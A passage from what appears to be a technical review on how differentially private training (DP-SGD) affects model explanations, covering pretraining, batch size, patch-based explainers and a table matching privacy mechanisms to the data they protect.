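When a system uses DP-SGD to protect its training records, developers can reduce the damage to explanations during training. The most established option is to start from a network pretrained on public data. Xu and Chen cite earlier work in which this raised the accuracy of private models by 30% over training from scratch. They also propose freezing parts of the network at different stages of training, and report that this improves performance. Frozen weights receive no noise, so freezing might also make gradient-based heat maps cleaner.

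These studies measured accuracy, fairness or robustness, not explanation quality. The closest evidence on explanations comes from Manna and Sett, who studied chest X-ray networks that were all pretrained on everyday photographs. The private and non-private heat maps still agreed poorly. Manna and Sett didn't test private networks trained from scratch, so their results don't show whether pretraining helps.

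Using larger batches is another common way to reduce gradient noise. If the noise added to the summed gradient stays the same, a batch ten times larger makes the noise in the average gradient ten times smaller. However, each record is then ten times as likely to be in the batch at each step, so keeping the same ε requires more noise or fewer steps, which offsets part of the gain. There seems to be no direct test of how batch size affects the attributions of private models.

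Researchers have compared explainers directly, but mostly on smoothness. Saifullah and colleagues found that patch-based explainers such as Occlusion preserved smoothness better than most gradient-based ones. The earlier linear model with 100 pixels shows when scoring patches should also help readers find the right region. The next table shows how often an irrelevant pixel or patch outranks a relevant one after private training.

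| What the explainer scores | Irrelevant outranks relevant |
|---|---|
| Single pixels | 14% |
| Patches of four, all relevant | 0.5% |
| Patches of four, one relevant | 36% |

Patches help when the evidence covers a large area, such as an enlarged heart on an X-ray, but they add noise from irrelevant pixels when the evidence is smaller than a patch, such as a thin fracture. Explainers designed for private models, such as BID-CAM for tumour scans, might avoid this compromise.

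### Matching the mechanism to the data

A single mechanism rarely protects everything, so a system that has to protect several kinds of data may need to combine mechanisms from different rows of this table. For example, adding noise to explanations doesn't stop an attacker from computing new ones from the model's predictions.

| What needs protection | Mechanism | Main cost | Evidence on explanation quality |
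|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Private training, with an explainer that uses no other private data | The model changes and is often less accurate | Tested directly, with lower AOPC for images and time series but a higher AOPC gap for intrusion detection |
| Reference records | Private fitting (Patel and colleagues) | Each new explanation can use more of the budget | 3.9 of the top five words shared with LIME at ε = 0.1 |
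| Reference records | Public records or a fixed baseline | A different point of comparison | Depends on the baseline, as it does without privacy |
| The query, from outsiders | Exact explanation for the person concerned, with access controls | No formal guarantee | No change to the explanation |
| The query, from the recipient | Noise on the finished scores | Little information left at ε = 1 | Follows from the size of the noise; experiments report conflicting results |
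| The query, when group patterns are enough | Noisy summaries (Sengupta and colleagues) | No individual explanation for outsiders | Best rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.9991, with protection for single time steps |
| The model's most important features | XRand (Nguyen and colleagues) | The top of the overall ranking is wrong | Deletion scores close to SHAP's, from a test too broad to detect most trades |
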